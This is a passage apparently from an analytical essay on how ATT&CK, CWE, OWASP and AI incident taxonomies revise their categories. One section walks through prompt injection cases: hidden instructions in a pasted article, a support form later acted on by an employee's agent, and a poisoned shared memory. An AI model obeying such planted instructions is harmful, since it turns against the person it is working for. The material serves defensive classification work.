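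Splitting a category can also break automated responses. Some companies program their systems to act on a tactic's code, for example by disconnecting a machine from the network when an alert is labeled TA0005. If someone moves the rule for disabled antivirus software to TA0112 without updating that program, the rule's alerts no longer trigger the disconnection, and the company loses its automatic response to the attacks that most need a fast one.

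Retiring TA0005 and issuing two new identifiers would probably have been better, although it would have caused more trouble at first. Every rule under the old tactic would have needed a new code, and automated responses that nobody updated would have stopped working for hidden attackers too. But people are more likely to repair a fault they can see, and any program can warn its user that a code no longer exists. Warning about a code whose meaning has changed takes a special check, like the one Elastic wrote.

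MITRE handled T1562 more safely. It names the replacement for each revoked technique, so anyone who looks up T1562.001, the old code for Disable or Modify Tools, can see that it became T1685. The new technique has the same name but a wider scope. Readers who go by the name can confuse the two, but software that matches identifiers will keep the old and new records apart.

### What happens to one hundred alerts

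To see how the split affects a company's statistics, suppose the company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month and attackers behave the same way before and after the split.

| What the alert shows | Alerts | Old tactic | New tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker only hid | 55 | TA0005 | TA0005 |
| The attacker only impaired defences | 30 | TA0005 | TA0112 |
| The attacker did both | 10 | TA0005 | TA0005 and TA0112 |
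| The attacker used a technique that moved | 5 | TA0005 | Execution |

Once the company has changed all its rules, TA0005 has 55 + 10 = 65 alerts and TA0112 has 30 + 10 = 40. A manager whose chart shows only TA0005 will see a fall of 35%. Adding the two counts gives 105, a rise of 5%, because 10 alerts are counted twice. Counting each alert once gives 95, a fall of 5%, because the total leaves out the alerts that moved to Execution, which now seems to have become more common.

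Elastic suggests filtering on both codes to see the old and new alerts together. In this example, the filter would return 100 alerts a month before the split and 95 after it. To get back to 100, the analyst must also filter on the techniques that moved, which is possible only if the alerts are labeled with the technique as well as the tactic.

The figures are more misleading while the company is still changing its rules. Suppose that in the first month it has changed the rules that produce 40 of the 100 alerts, and that these alerts have the same mix as the rest. Then 26 of the 40 still have the code TA0005, as do all of the other 60, for a total of 86. If the company changes the remaining rules before the second month, the total falls to 65. A chart of TA0005 then shows 100, 86 and 65, which looks like a steady decline in attacks but only reflects how quickly the staff edited the rules.

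If the company had classified the same alerts under both versions for a month, it could have measured how much the new rules changed the counts. Without that comparison, it can at least mark the date of each rule change on the chart.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Maintainers who record prompt injection as a single category face a similar decision. Direct and indirect injection need different responses. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, so the company can find the messages in its chat log, close the account and check what the model revealed. In an indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and closing the account would only lock the victim out. The company has to find the page or email that contains the attacker's text, stop its agents from reading it, and identify the agents that have already read it.

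A category for direct injection would therefore need advice on monitoring users and limiting what an ordinary user can make the model do. A category for indirect injection would need advice on tracing outside content and limiting the agent's privileges.

The boundary is less clear than the names suggest. Consider three cases:

1. **Pasted text.** A user copies an article into the chat box and asks for a summary. The article contains instructions from an attacker, perhaps in characters that the screen does not show.
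2. **A support form.** A customer types instructions into a company's support form. An employee's agent later reads the request and follows them, using the employee's access.
3. **A shared memory.** Someone tells an office assistant to remember a false instruction, and the assistant follows it a week later while working for a colleague.

An analyst might call the injection direct in each case because a person entered the text through an ordinary input, but the model was acting for somebody who did not write the instructions. ATLAS describes indirect injection as coming through a separate channel, which easily fits the support form but probably doesn't fit the pasted article.

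A better rule would classify an injection by who wrote the instructions. It is direct if they came from the person whose request the model was carrying out when it followed them, and indirect otherwise. All three cases would then be indirect, which fits the response because the company has to protect the person the agent was working for. The drawback is that a chat log shows what somebody pasted but not who wrote it. A user could also paste an attack on purpose and pretend to be a victim. Analysts who cannot tell whether an injection was direct or indirect should record only "prompt injection".

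They can do that only if the general category still exists, so maintainers should keep it, with its present identifier and meaning, and add direct and indirect injection beneath it, each with a new identifier. ATT&CK identifies a sub-technique by adding a number to the parent's identifier, as in T1685.001, so software can count its cases under the parent even if the sub-technique is missing from the software's own list. The same pattern would work here. An attack that uses both routes would get both new identifiers but count once under the parent.

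The worst choice would be to keep the old identifier for direct injection because people knew about that type first. Old records of indirect injection would then look like records of direct injection. As attackers moved from chat boxes to web pages and emails, a chart of records under the old identifier would appear to show prompt injection declining.

CWE could make this mistake if it gave indirect injection its own entry and told analysts to stop filing indirect cases under CWE-1427. The older entry would then become narrower while keeping its number, as TA0005 did. CWE can avoid this by leaving the definition of CWE-1427 unchanged and letting analysts assign both entries to the same flaw.

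Replacing prompt injection with two separate categories would be premature. Only 29 flaws are listed under CWE-1427, so each new category would be small, and much of its change from year to year would be due to chance. In a ranked top ten such as OWASP's, a second entry would also push out another risk. Readers might also think prompt injection is more dangerous just because it appears twice. OWASP can keep one entry for prompt injection and give separate advice on direct and indirect injection within it.

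## Merging, retiring and renaming categories

Adding and splitting categories makes a taxonomy longer, and eventually its maintainers have to merge some categories, retire others and rename those whose names no longer fit. OWASP has had to do this often because its list for LLM applications is limited to ten entries. Two of the ten categories it published in 2023 no longer have their own entry, and most of the others have changed in name, scope or both.

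### When two categories should become one

Two categories are good candidates for a merger if the same fixes work against both, the same tests and monitoring find both, and analysts cannot reliably tell them apart, which maintainers can measure. The first two conditions are also the ones for adding a new attack to an existing category.

Suppose two analysts separately sort 100 cases into two categories. If they agree on only 55, they have done little better than tossing coins, which would produce agreement on about 50. The count for each category then means very little, although the total is still sound. The maintainers should first rewrite the definitions and repeat the exercise, since the wording may be the only problem. If agreement stays low and defenders would respond the same way to both categories, merging them loses little useful information.

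If two categories need different fixes, merging them hides a distinction that defenders need, even if analysts struggle to see it. In that case, it is better to keep both categories under a common parent.

The main danger of merging categories is that a common problem hides a rare but severe one. Suppose a company has 95 denial-of-service attacks, which overload its AI system, and 5 model thefts a year. If the thefts double and nothing else changes, the merged total rises from 100 to 105. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 10, so nobody would notice. A rise from 5 to 10 could also be chance, but a manager who saw the thefts counted separately would probably at least ask what the thieves took.

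MITRE combined categories without losing detail in ATT&CK's section on industrial control systems. In April 2026, it replaced nine small techniques with sub-techniques under broader parents. Two of the nine, Block Command Message and Block Reporting Message, now come under Block Operational Technology Message. Command messages carry instructions to a machine, while reporting messages carry information about the machine to its operators, so blocking reporting messages can leave operators unaware that a tank is overfilling. A manager can look at the combined figure, and an engineer can still see the two kinds of blocking separately. The change required nine new codes but caused little disruption, because each old code has exactly one successor.

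### What became of OWASP's ten entries

OWASP (2023) drew on nearly 500 experts for the first edition. Team members wrote up 43 threats, and several rounds of voting reduced these to ten. The next edition, for 2025, appeared in November 2024. OWASP (2026) published the latest on 3 August 2026. The numbers in the table are ranks.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection |
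| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 5. Improper Output Handling | 10. Improper Output Handling |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 4. Data and Model Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning |
| 4. Model Denial of Service | 10. Unbounded Consumption | 6. Unbounded Consumption |
| 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3. Supply Chain | 4. Supply Chain |
| 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
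| 7. Insecure Plugin Design | No entry; some advice in Excessive Agency | No entry |
| 8. Excessive Agency | 6. Excessive Agency | 3. Excessive Agency |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Misinformation | 7. Misinformation |
| 10. Model Theft | No entry; partly in Unbounded Consumption | No entry |
| No entry | 7. System Prompt Leakage | 8. Hidden Context Exposure |
| No entry | 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

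The 2025 edition added two entries on topics where OWASP's community had asked for guidance (OWASP, 2024). System Prompt Leakage covered attacks that reveal a developer's standing instructions to a model. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covered systems that look up documents and pass them to the model with the user's question. Adding these entries meant removing two old ones. The announcement describes how denial of service changed but does not mention plugin design, model theft or overreliance.

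Denial of service changed least when it was renamed Unbounded Consumption. OWASP describes the new category as an expansion that includes resource management and unexpected costs, although the 2023 summary had already mentioned high costs. The new name better suits attacks that run up a company's computing bill without interrupting the service, which few people would call denial of service.

The bigger change was moving part of model theft into the same entry. OWASP's 2023 examples of model theft included an attacker breaking into a company's model storage, an employee leaking the model, and someone training a copy on its answers to many queries. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* gives examples of copying by query but none of break-ins or leaks. OWASP reasons that overloading a service, running up its owner's bill and cloning a model all depend on a system that allows too many queries.

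This argument is fair when someone copies a model by querying it, because a limit on requests hinders both flooding and copying. It is weaker for detection, because a flood is obvious within minutes, whereas someone copying a model can spread the queries over months and look like an ordinary customer. The argument fails for a stolen file, because an employee who copies the model onto a disk doesn't need to send it any queries.

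OWASP's 2025 entry on Unbounded Consumption still has the right advice for stolen model files. It recommends strict access controls on stored models and a central inventory of them. A company that follows every recommendation in the entry will be fairly well protected, but a developer worried about a stolen file is unlikely to look there. Model theft no longer appears in the headings, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the 2025 edition as having dropped it.

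The 2026 edition moved the entry even further from theft. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now centres on attackers who cause very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. It recommends spending caps and limits that account for how much text a request involves. Someone who pays for thousands of queries to copy a model does not fit the description of these attackers well.

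Insecure Plugin Design was for developers who write plugins, the add-ons a model can call for tasks such as searching a database. One typical mistake was to accept a complete database command from the model as text. OWASP mainly advised developers to accept only separate parameters, such as a name and a date, and to check the type and range of each. Third-party plugins came under supply chain risks instead.

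Some of this advice remains in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which gained a recommendation to sanitise inputs and test code for security flaws, but the advice on parameters is missing. Excessive agency is also a different problem, since an agent may have exactly the permissions it needs and still call a plugin that mishandles its input. Removing permissions limits the damage, but someone still has to repair the plugin, and that is usually not the person who sets the permissions.

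The ninth entry in OWASP's list changed from overreliance in 2023 to misinformation in 2025. The 2023 entry covered people and systems that depend on a model without checking its work. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* covers models that produce false but credible-looking information, and treats overreliance as "a related issue". Most cases fit both entries. For example, if a model recommends a software package that does not exist and a developer installs a malicious one of the same name, the model was wrong and the developer should have checked.

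One of OWASP's 2023 examples of overreliance no longer fits now that the category is called misinformation. In the example, a model plagiarises an article and the publisher prints the result without noticing. The publisher relied too much on the model, but every sentence in the article may be true. The new name also shifts responsibility away from the model's users. A company that reads about overreliance will think about who reviews the output, while one that reads about misinformation may look for a more accurate model and leave the review as it was.

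### How a limit of ten shapes the categories

In 2026, OWASP kept all ten categories and, as Real Python notes, changed the order of eight. Because this left no free places, OWASP widened existing entries to cover new attacks. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images, sound and video, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. Data and Model Poisoning now includes attacks on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.

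Merging can also change the order of the list. The 2026 edition was the first to check the community's vote against recorded incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Suppose one risk has 500 incidents and two others have 300 each. The first leads, but if OWASP merges the other two, the new entry has 600 incidents and moves to the top, even though the attacks haven't changed. Merging may affect the vote in a similar way, since someone who worries about only one half of a merged entry will still vote for it.

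OWASP could avoid much of this by separating the catalogue from the ranking. CWE's Top 25 ranks the most dangerous weaknesses from a full list of more than 900, and a weakness that falls out of the ranking keeps its number and its page. OWASP could likewise keep permanent entries for model theft and plugin design and let its members vote on which ten entries to feature each year. The 43 threats from 2023 would have been a natural start. Volunteers would have more entries to keep up to date, but they could review those outside the top ten only occasionally.

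The ranking also determines OWASP's codes, which makes them poor identifiers. In a draft from OWASP (2023), LLM10 meant Insecure Plugins. It meant Model Theft by October of that year, Unbounded Consumption in 2025 and Improper Output Handling in 2026. OWASP now adds the year, as in LLM10:2025, but people often leave it out. Referring to "the current list" is not much clearer. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* reports that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

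### A second list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with codes that begin with ASI. The 2026 edition of the older list then defined the boundary between them. According to Invicti, the older list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the newer one covers a model that has tools and memory and takes actions with consequences outside the conversation. A program that drafts emails for an employee to send belongs mainly under the older list. If it can also look up customers and send the emails itself, it belongs under the newer list too.

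The new list gave OWASP room for ten more entries, and some of them cover risks that the 2025 edition had dropped to make room for others. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers part of what used to come under plugin design. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers people trusting an agent too readily, which was part of overreliance.

But the first list still covers agents. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third in the edition that set the boundary between the two lists, and its entry now refers readers to the agents' list. OWASP GenAI Security Project members also mapped the lists to each other, which is useful because many attacks belong in both. A company that counts incidents by OWASP code has to use only one list for its totals or count some attacks twice.

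A developer can also turn a component into an actor by changing a setting, such as letting the email program send without approval. If the company classifies incidents by product, all the product's later incidents may then move to the other list, including those that have nothing to do with sending emails. Classifying each incident by whether the model took an action would be more reliable.

### New labels and new meanings

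People are least likely to notice a change when a category keeps its label but gets a new meaning. OWASP's output handling category got a new label first and a new meaning later. For 2025, OWASP changed "Insecure" to "Improper" in the label. The definition still opened with almost the same words about insufficient checking of what a model produces before other software uses it, so old records were still correct.

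In 2026 the "Improper Output Handling" entry kept its name but was expanded to explicitly cover text containing terminal control codes, and programs that automatically load an image or page from an address in the model's output. An attacker can use such an address to send out stolen data. A security team that searches its reports for the category name will find old and new cases together, with no sign that analysts applied a wider definition to the new ones.

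System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which covers anything the model can see and the user cannot. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists examples including user roles, permission models and descriptions of the tools a model can use, all of which can help attackers plan. Meiri, who works for the security company Akamai, reports that in research on more than 170 AI assistants, an assistant might refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal which tools it had. Akamai sells a product that detects such probing, but the finding is easy to believe because questions about what an assistant can do are ordinary.

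The new label is an improvement here. Every case of system prompt leakage is also a case of hidden context exposure, so old records can move to the new category automatically. But some cases of hidden context exposure don't involve a system prompt, so an analyst who wants to continue the old series has to pick out the new cases that do.

The change from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in ATLAS is harder to judge. MITRE listed it in September 2025 among updates to existing techniques, with the old name in brackets. The old definition described attackers using their access to a language model to compromise connected plugins, while the new one describes attackers using their access to an AI agent to invoke its tools. Both cover much the same results, such as reading private data and running code.

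The main change is from "compromise" to "invoke". When an attacker gets an agent to send a private file with its email tool, the tool works as its developer intended, so "compromised" is an odd description, but the attacker has invoked it. An analyst going by the old label might have left this case out, although the old definition allowed it. The new label is therefore closer to what the technique always covered, and most old records should still fit.

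The scope may have narrowed in one respect. A chatbot with a single weather plugin was clearly a language model with a plugin, but not everyone would call it an agent. MITRE could settle this with one sentence in the definition. An example of a tool that works correctly but still does harm would also help, since the old label obscured this case.

CWE's biggest renaming came in version 5.0, which replaced the term "Category" with "Grouping" because people had long confused categories with classes. A class is a broad kind of weakness, while a category was only a container for related entries, such as those that bear on a particular coding guide. Both had numbers in the same format, so an analyst could easily assign a category's number to a vulnerability and record nothing about the developer's mistake.

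For human readers, this is a new label with the old meaning. But a program that looks for an element called "Category" in the new data file will not find one. CWE called this a breaking change. It published a draft and test data on 3 September 2026, repeated the warning on 5 October and released version 5.0 on 28 October. On the same day it released version 4.21, which keeps the old format, so a program breaks only if its owner switches to the new file without adapting the program. Eight weeks would have been short notice without version 4.21. Toolmakers still have a reason to switch, because the old format shows some of the new information only as notes.

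### Retiring a category

ATT&CK revokes techniques that have a successor and deprecates those that have none. This distinction matters most for software. A program that finds a revoked code can follow the link to its successor and update the record automatically. If the code is deprecated, the program should keep the record as it is and refer new cases to a person.

OWASP's lists do not make this distinction. For example, a company whose scanner reports Insecure Plugin Design has to decide for itself whether to replace it with Excessive Agency, Supply Chain or no category. OWASP keeps the old entries online in its *LLM Top 10 2023-24*, so the company can at least look up what the code used to mean.

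Maintainers should be slow to retire a category just because nobody has reported a case recently. Victims may not have noticed the attacks, and attackers return to old methods when defenders stop watching for them. An unused entry does little harm in a catalogue with no fixed length. Better reasons to retire a category are that it duplicates another, that its definition rests on a mistake, or that analysts keep using it for cases that belong elsewhere.

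Retiring a category can also turn out to be a mistake. In version 20, MITRE brought back the mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in April 2022. It covers harmful apps that reach a phone by some route other than an official app store, such as a link in a message. Attackers kept sending such links while the technique was retired, and analysts had to file these cases elsewhere or leave them out. A chart of the technique over the decade will therefore show a gap caused by the retirement rather than by a change in attackers' behavior.

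MITRE could restore the technique easily because it had kept the record and had not reused the identifier. Old cases matched the technique again as soon as it returned.

### What librarians learned from Dewey

Librarians have faced this problem since Melvil Dewey published his decimal classification in 1876. Libraries wrote its numbers on the spines and catalogue cards of their books, so if a number changed its meaning, somebody had to find and relabel every affected book. In the second edition, in 1885, Dewey therefore promised that the numbers would not change, a policy that became known as the integrity of numbers.

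The promise made the scheme popular, but it also fixed a nineteenth-century view of knowledge. Psychology still sits beside philosophy, where Dewey put it. Editors had to fit new sciences into gaps, with longer and longer numbers. Later editors gave more weight to keeping pace with knowledge, and from 1958 they rebuilt selected parts of the scheme from scratch, called phoenix schedules, and reused old numbers for new subjects. A library then had to relabel its books or put up with two subjects under one number, much as users of ATT&CK now do with TA0005.

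In *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (2012), the information scientist Joseph Tennis traced eugenics through these revisions. The subject entered Dewey's scheme in the early twentieth century as a topic in biology. Later editions moved it, and it ended up mainly under social problems and health. A reader who looks under the current number will miss older books that a library never relabelled. Tennis uses the term "collocative integrity" for how well a scheme keeps works on the same subject together as the scheme changes.

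Dewey's editors had good reason to move eugenics. Few people now regard it as a branch of biology, and leaving it there would have saved librarians some work but misled new readers. But the old number would have been more useful with a note on where the subject went and when. Such notes took a lot of work to maintain in paper catalogues, but they take almost none in a taxonomy stored as a data file.

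In 2023, OWASP gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. CWE now advises analysts to consider a different entry for jailbreaking. Anyone who collects reports classified as prompt injection from 2023 to 2026 will therefore find many jailbreaks in the early years and fewer later, even if people are jailbreaking models as much as ever.

### Rules for identifiers, labels, synonyms and successors

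Maintainers should never give an identifier a second meaning, or include in it anything likely to change, such as a rank or a word from the label. When they revise a definition, they can check whether a sample of old cases still fits. If all the cases fit, the category has stayed the same or become wider and can keep its identifier, with a note of the revision's date and what it added. If some no longer fit, the category has become narrower and needs a new identifier. This is stricter than most maintainers' practice, but old records are usually the hardest thing to repair.

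Labels can change more freely, because people can adapt to a new name if they can find the old one. A good label describes what the definition covers and avoids fashionable product terms. OWASP's 2025 entry on Excessive Agency notes that vendors call the same thing a tool, a skill or a plugin, and uses "extension" instead, though "plugin" still appears in several of its sentences. It also refers to Insecure Output Handling, a label that the same edition had replaced. A maintainer can catch such leftovers by searching the whole taxonomy for the old label before each release.

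Old labels should stay in the record as synonyms so that searches still work, but a bare list of synonyms can mislead because it doesn't separate former names from partial matches. "LLM Plugin Compromise" is a former name, while "Excessive Agency" only partially matches CWE-250, which lists it as an alternative term. CWE 5.0 lets maintainers record an alternative term's role, such as abbreviation or different spelling. Roles for former names and partial matches would be even more useful. For terms like jailbreaking, the record should also give the years in which people used the term interchangeably with another term.

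Every retired category needs a status, a date and either a successor or a statement that there is none. If there are several successors, the maintainers should explain how to choose between them. Links to other taxonomies also need version numbers. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition has a single appendix that maps its entries to nine other frameworks and gives the version of each, so a later change to ATLAS or CWE will not alter the mapping unnoticed.

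Under these rules, OWASP would have retired Model Theft in 2024 with a short note. In it, OWASP would have assigned cases where an attacker copied a model through queries to Unbounded Consumption, and acknowledged that cases where someone broke in or leaked the file had no successor on the list. Having to acknowledge that gap might well have persuaded OWASP to keep the entry.

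## Classifying AI incidents when the failures are new

The maintainers of ATT&CK and CWE usually know roughly how an attack works before they classify it, but people who classify AI incidents often don't. They start with a harm, usually as a journalist described it, and in many cases there was no attack. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel, allegedly while driving itself, and caused a pile-up (Incident 434 in the database). ATLAS would have no entry for this crash because there was no attacker.

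### What incident reports leave out

The editors of the AI Incident Database rely mainly on public sources such as news articles and lawsuits. The company involved often knows more than it has disclosed, such as which model it was using. In other cases nobody knows, because the company kept no logs or somebody destroyed them. A law that forced companies to report incidents would therefore fill only some of the gaps. Even with complete logs, an analyst may be unable to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

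It can also be hard to say what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside the authorities knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued for years, with some families losing their children to foster care. The database has a single record for the scandal, although each family could have had its own. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the election. The harm was to society, and it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered.

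Many incidents never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists what must happen first. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% would get through all six.

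Incident databases will probably record some new kinds of failure and miss others. Journalists like novelty, so a chatbot that does something shocking will probably be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes probably won't be, because the people it turns down have no reason to suspect the model. Laws will not solve this problem soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, reporting duties in the EU and California were narrow and neither jurisdiction required the reports to be public.

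An incident taxonomy has to work even when the technical cause of an incident is unknown. If it required a cause for every incident, the people classifying them would have to guess, and readers couldn't tell those guesses from confirmed causes in the yearly totals.

### Keeping the record apart from its codes

The AI Incident Database accommodates new kinds of failure by separating the record of an incident from any classification of it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the original design, in which an incident was little more than a number linking all the reports about one event. Incidents had no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more, and companies and campaigners would have struggled to agree on a title. Incidents have titles now, but the database still identifies them by number.

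Researchers attach each taxonomy to the incident number as a separate set of codes, so two taxonomies can classify the same incident differently without either having to change. A researcher can also create a taxonomy years later and apply it to old incidents, because the original reports are still available. A company that stored only the code TA0005 with its security alerts cannot reclassify old alerts this way.

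Somebody still has to read the incident reports. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents, of which 214 had codes from one of its two main taxonomies and 188 from the other. Mengesha and colleagues give a total of 1,460 incidents in 2026. If an analyst needed 20 minutes for each, recoding them all would take about 12 weeks of full-time work. That is manageable for a major revision, but too much for every small change to a definition.

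### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed putting these in a class of their own. They defined the terms as follows:

- An **incident** is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.
- An **issue** is a harm that somebody says an AI system could cause, or may already have caused without anyone noticing.
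- A **variant** is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident.

One example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none described a known misidentification, so the editors had not accepted them as incidents. The editors could instead record the system as an issue straight away. If it later misidentified somebody, they could add an incident and attach the earlier reports.

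If an AI system misidentified a thousand people, recording each case as a separate incident would overwhelm the editors who check new incidents and the people who classify them. The "variant" category was proposed for this situation, which generative models had made common because they can repeat nearly the same failure for thousands of users. Editors would investigate the earliest known case and file the rest under it as variants.

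McGregor and colleagues extended the incident identifier to cover variants. It consists of codes for the issuing organisation, the incident and the variant, so AIID:72.3 would be the third variant of Incident 72. A plain "72" still means the incident as first reported, so old citations remain valid. Countries that set up their own databases could use their own codes as the prefix.

The weak point is the requirement that variants have the same causes, since the causes are often unknown. An editor who files two similar chatbot failures together is guessing that they have the same cause. If the editor later learns that someone tampered with one of the chatbots, that variant needs to become an incident with its own number. Editors can also miss a new type of failure for a while if it looks like a variant of an old one. They can reduce this risk by keeping a short account of each variant and rereading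 a sample from time to time.

Even with variants, the number of records is a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 records each summarised many cases, including one based on OpenAI's figures for its users, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

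The OECD's monitor uses "hazard" for roughly what the AI Incident Database calls an "issue", and Paeth and colleagues planned to align the two terms. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026. It groups news articles automatically and may create a second entry for the same event if another article appears more than four days later, so duplicates are probably part of why it has more entries than the AI Incident Database.

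### One arrest in two taxonomies

In 2017, Facebook's translation software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him and released him some hours later. This is Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database, and the database's two main taxonomies would record quite different things about it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its AI Harm Taxonomy to record who was harmed and how. Analysts first decide whether a harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harms, such as many violations of rights, are harder to observe and depend more on social norms. An analyst would probably classify the wrongful arrest as a violation of rights. If the man had lost a day's wages, that would be a tangible loss as well. The analyst would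 also record details such as the place, the date and the organisations involved.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is for engineers who want to know why a system failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, use Incident 72 to show how it works:

1. The analyst finds the system's goal in the news report, which here is translation.
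2. The analyst looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see what methods those systems used.
3. With these examples and some expert knowledge, the analyst infers how Facebook's system probably worked.
4. The analyst then infers what probably went wrong, again comparing it with similar incidents.

The analyst labels each code "known" or "potential" and saves the supporting passage and the reasoning. Of the codes for the first 41 incidents, 51% were potential. Analysts recorded an average of 1.2 goals per incident but 3.8 causes, perhaps partly because they often could not tell which of several causes was right.

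| | CSET | GMF |
|---|---|---|
| What the news report shows | Police arrested a man | The system translated a post |
| What the analyst must judge | Whether the harm was tangible | How the system worked and why it failed |
| If Facebook later explained the error | The codes would probably stay the same | A potential cause could become known |
| If an attacker had caused the error | The harm would stay the same | The cause would change |

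The CSET taxonomy handles new failures better than GMF because it classifies incidents by harm, and the same harm, such as a wrongful arrest, can have many technical causes. Its figures on harm stay comparable when the technology changes, but they are little help to an engineer deciding what to repair. GMF would help the engineer more, and its list of causes is open, so an analyst who finds a new cause can add it immediately. However, two analysts may add the same cause under different names, and somebody then has to merge the entries.

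GMF also doesn't cover some serious incidents. Incident 544 concerns deepfakes in Turkey's 2023 presidential election. The software that made them worked as intended, so there was no technical failure to classify. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying GMF to such cases. That is reasonable as long as analysts record "does not apply" instead of leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody has looked at the case yet.

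### What the OECD asks for

Each incident database has its own definition of an incident and its own list of harms, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. The OECD wants countries to agree on a common form before each builds its own system. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database, and reduced them to 29.

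Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. A person could report the Facebook arrest without giving the date, the country, the company or the technical cause. This makes it easier to report a failure that nobody understands yet, but some reports will be useless for studying trends. The date, at least, could have been mandatory, with "unknown" as an option.

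The form has a separate question on whether the incident involved several AI systems interacting. This is a good way to handle a new kind of failure because analysts can count such incidents across all types of harm without removing them from any other category.

One of the answers to the question on the system's role is less well designed because it combines "overreliance and intentional misuse". A doctor who trusts an AI's wrong diagnosis has little in common with a criminal who uses AI for fraud. The form also asks for a written explanation, so an analyst who reads it can tell the two apart, but an automated count of the answers would group them together.

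Perset and colleagues planned to test the form by letting people submit reports to the OECD's monitor, and to label news stories using the same questions. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues described the monitor's entries as coming from news articles. Such articles will rarely contain answers to all 29 questions.

### How the MIT repository made room for new risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing reports and papers, including some that may never have happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, also uses the repository's categories to classify real incidents in its AI Incident Tracker.

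In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the main taxonomy by looking for cases that did not fit. They first tried an existing taxonomy of six areas of risk from language models on 100 risks. Many of the misfits concerned AI systems that were unsafe or failed, so they added a seventh area for these, along with several smaller categories. They tested the revised taxonomy on another 100 risks, changed it again, and then coded the remaining 577. At that point they split a category about AI systems pursuing their own goals, because it mixed what a system does with what it can do. For example, a system that can help design a weapon is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own.

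The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy was published with seven domains and 23 subdomains, and its *Repository Updates* (2024) lists the same numbers for version 2, released in December 2024. Version 3, released in April 2025, added a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, which covers conflict and collusion between AI agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, links the addition to recent research on how agents interact.

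Suppose two shops use agents to set their prices, and the agents respond to each other until both shops' prices have tripled. A coder using version 2 might have chosen "lack of capability or robustness", although each agent did what its owner wanted. "Multi-agent risks" is clearly better. But coders must choose a single subdomain for each risk, so if one agent tricks another into revealing customer data, the coder has to pick either multi-agent risks or privacy. The OECD's separate question avoids this choice.

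The evidence for the new subdomain was thin by some standards. The subdomain contained 3% of the risks in version 3, drawn from 5% of the documents, or about three out of 65. One of the newly added documents was entirely about multi-agent risks. This is enough under literary warrant, the librarians' rule that a class needs literature to put in it. In a database of real incidents, a new class should also need actual cases.

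The categories have changed little since then. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risks in December 2025 but no new subdomain. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026), a journal article published in March 2026, counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. In August 2026 the project still listed version 4 as the latest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool new in 2026, a website that shows risks, incidents and government documents side by side for each subdomain. Users can see where people have predicted many harms but reported few, though they can't tell from the website whether those harms are rare or just hard to notice.

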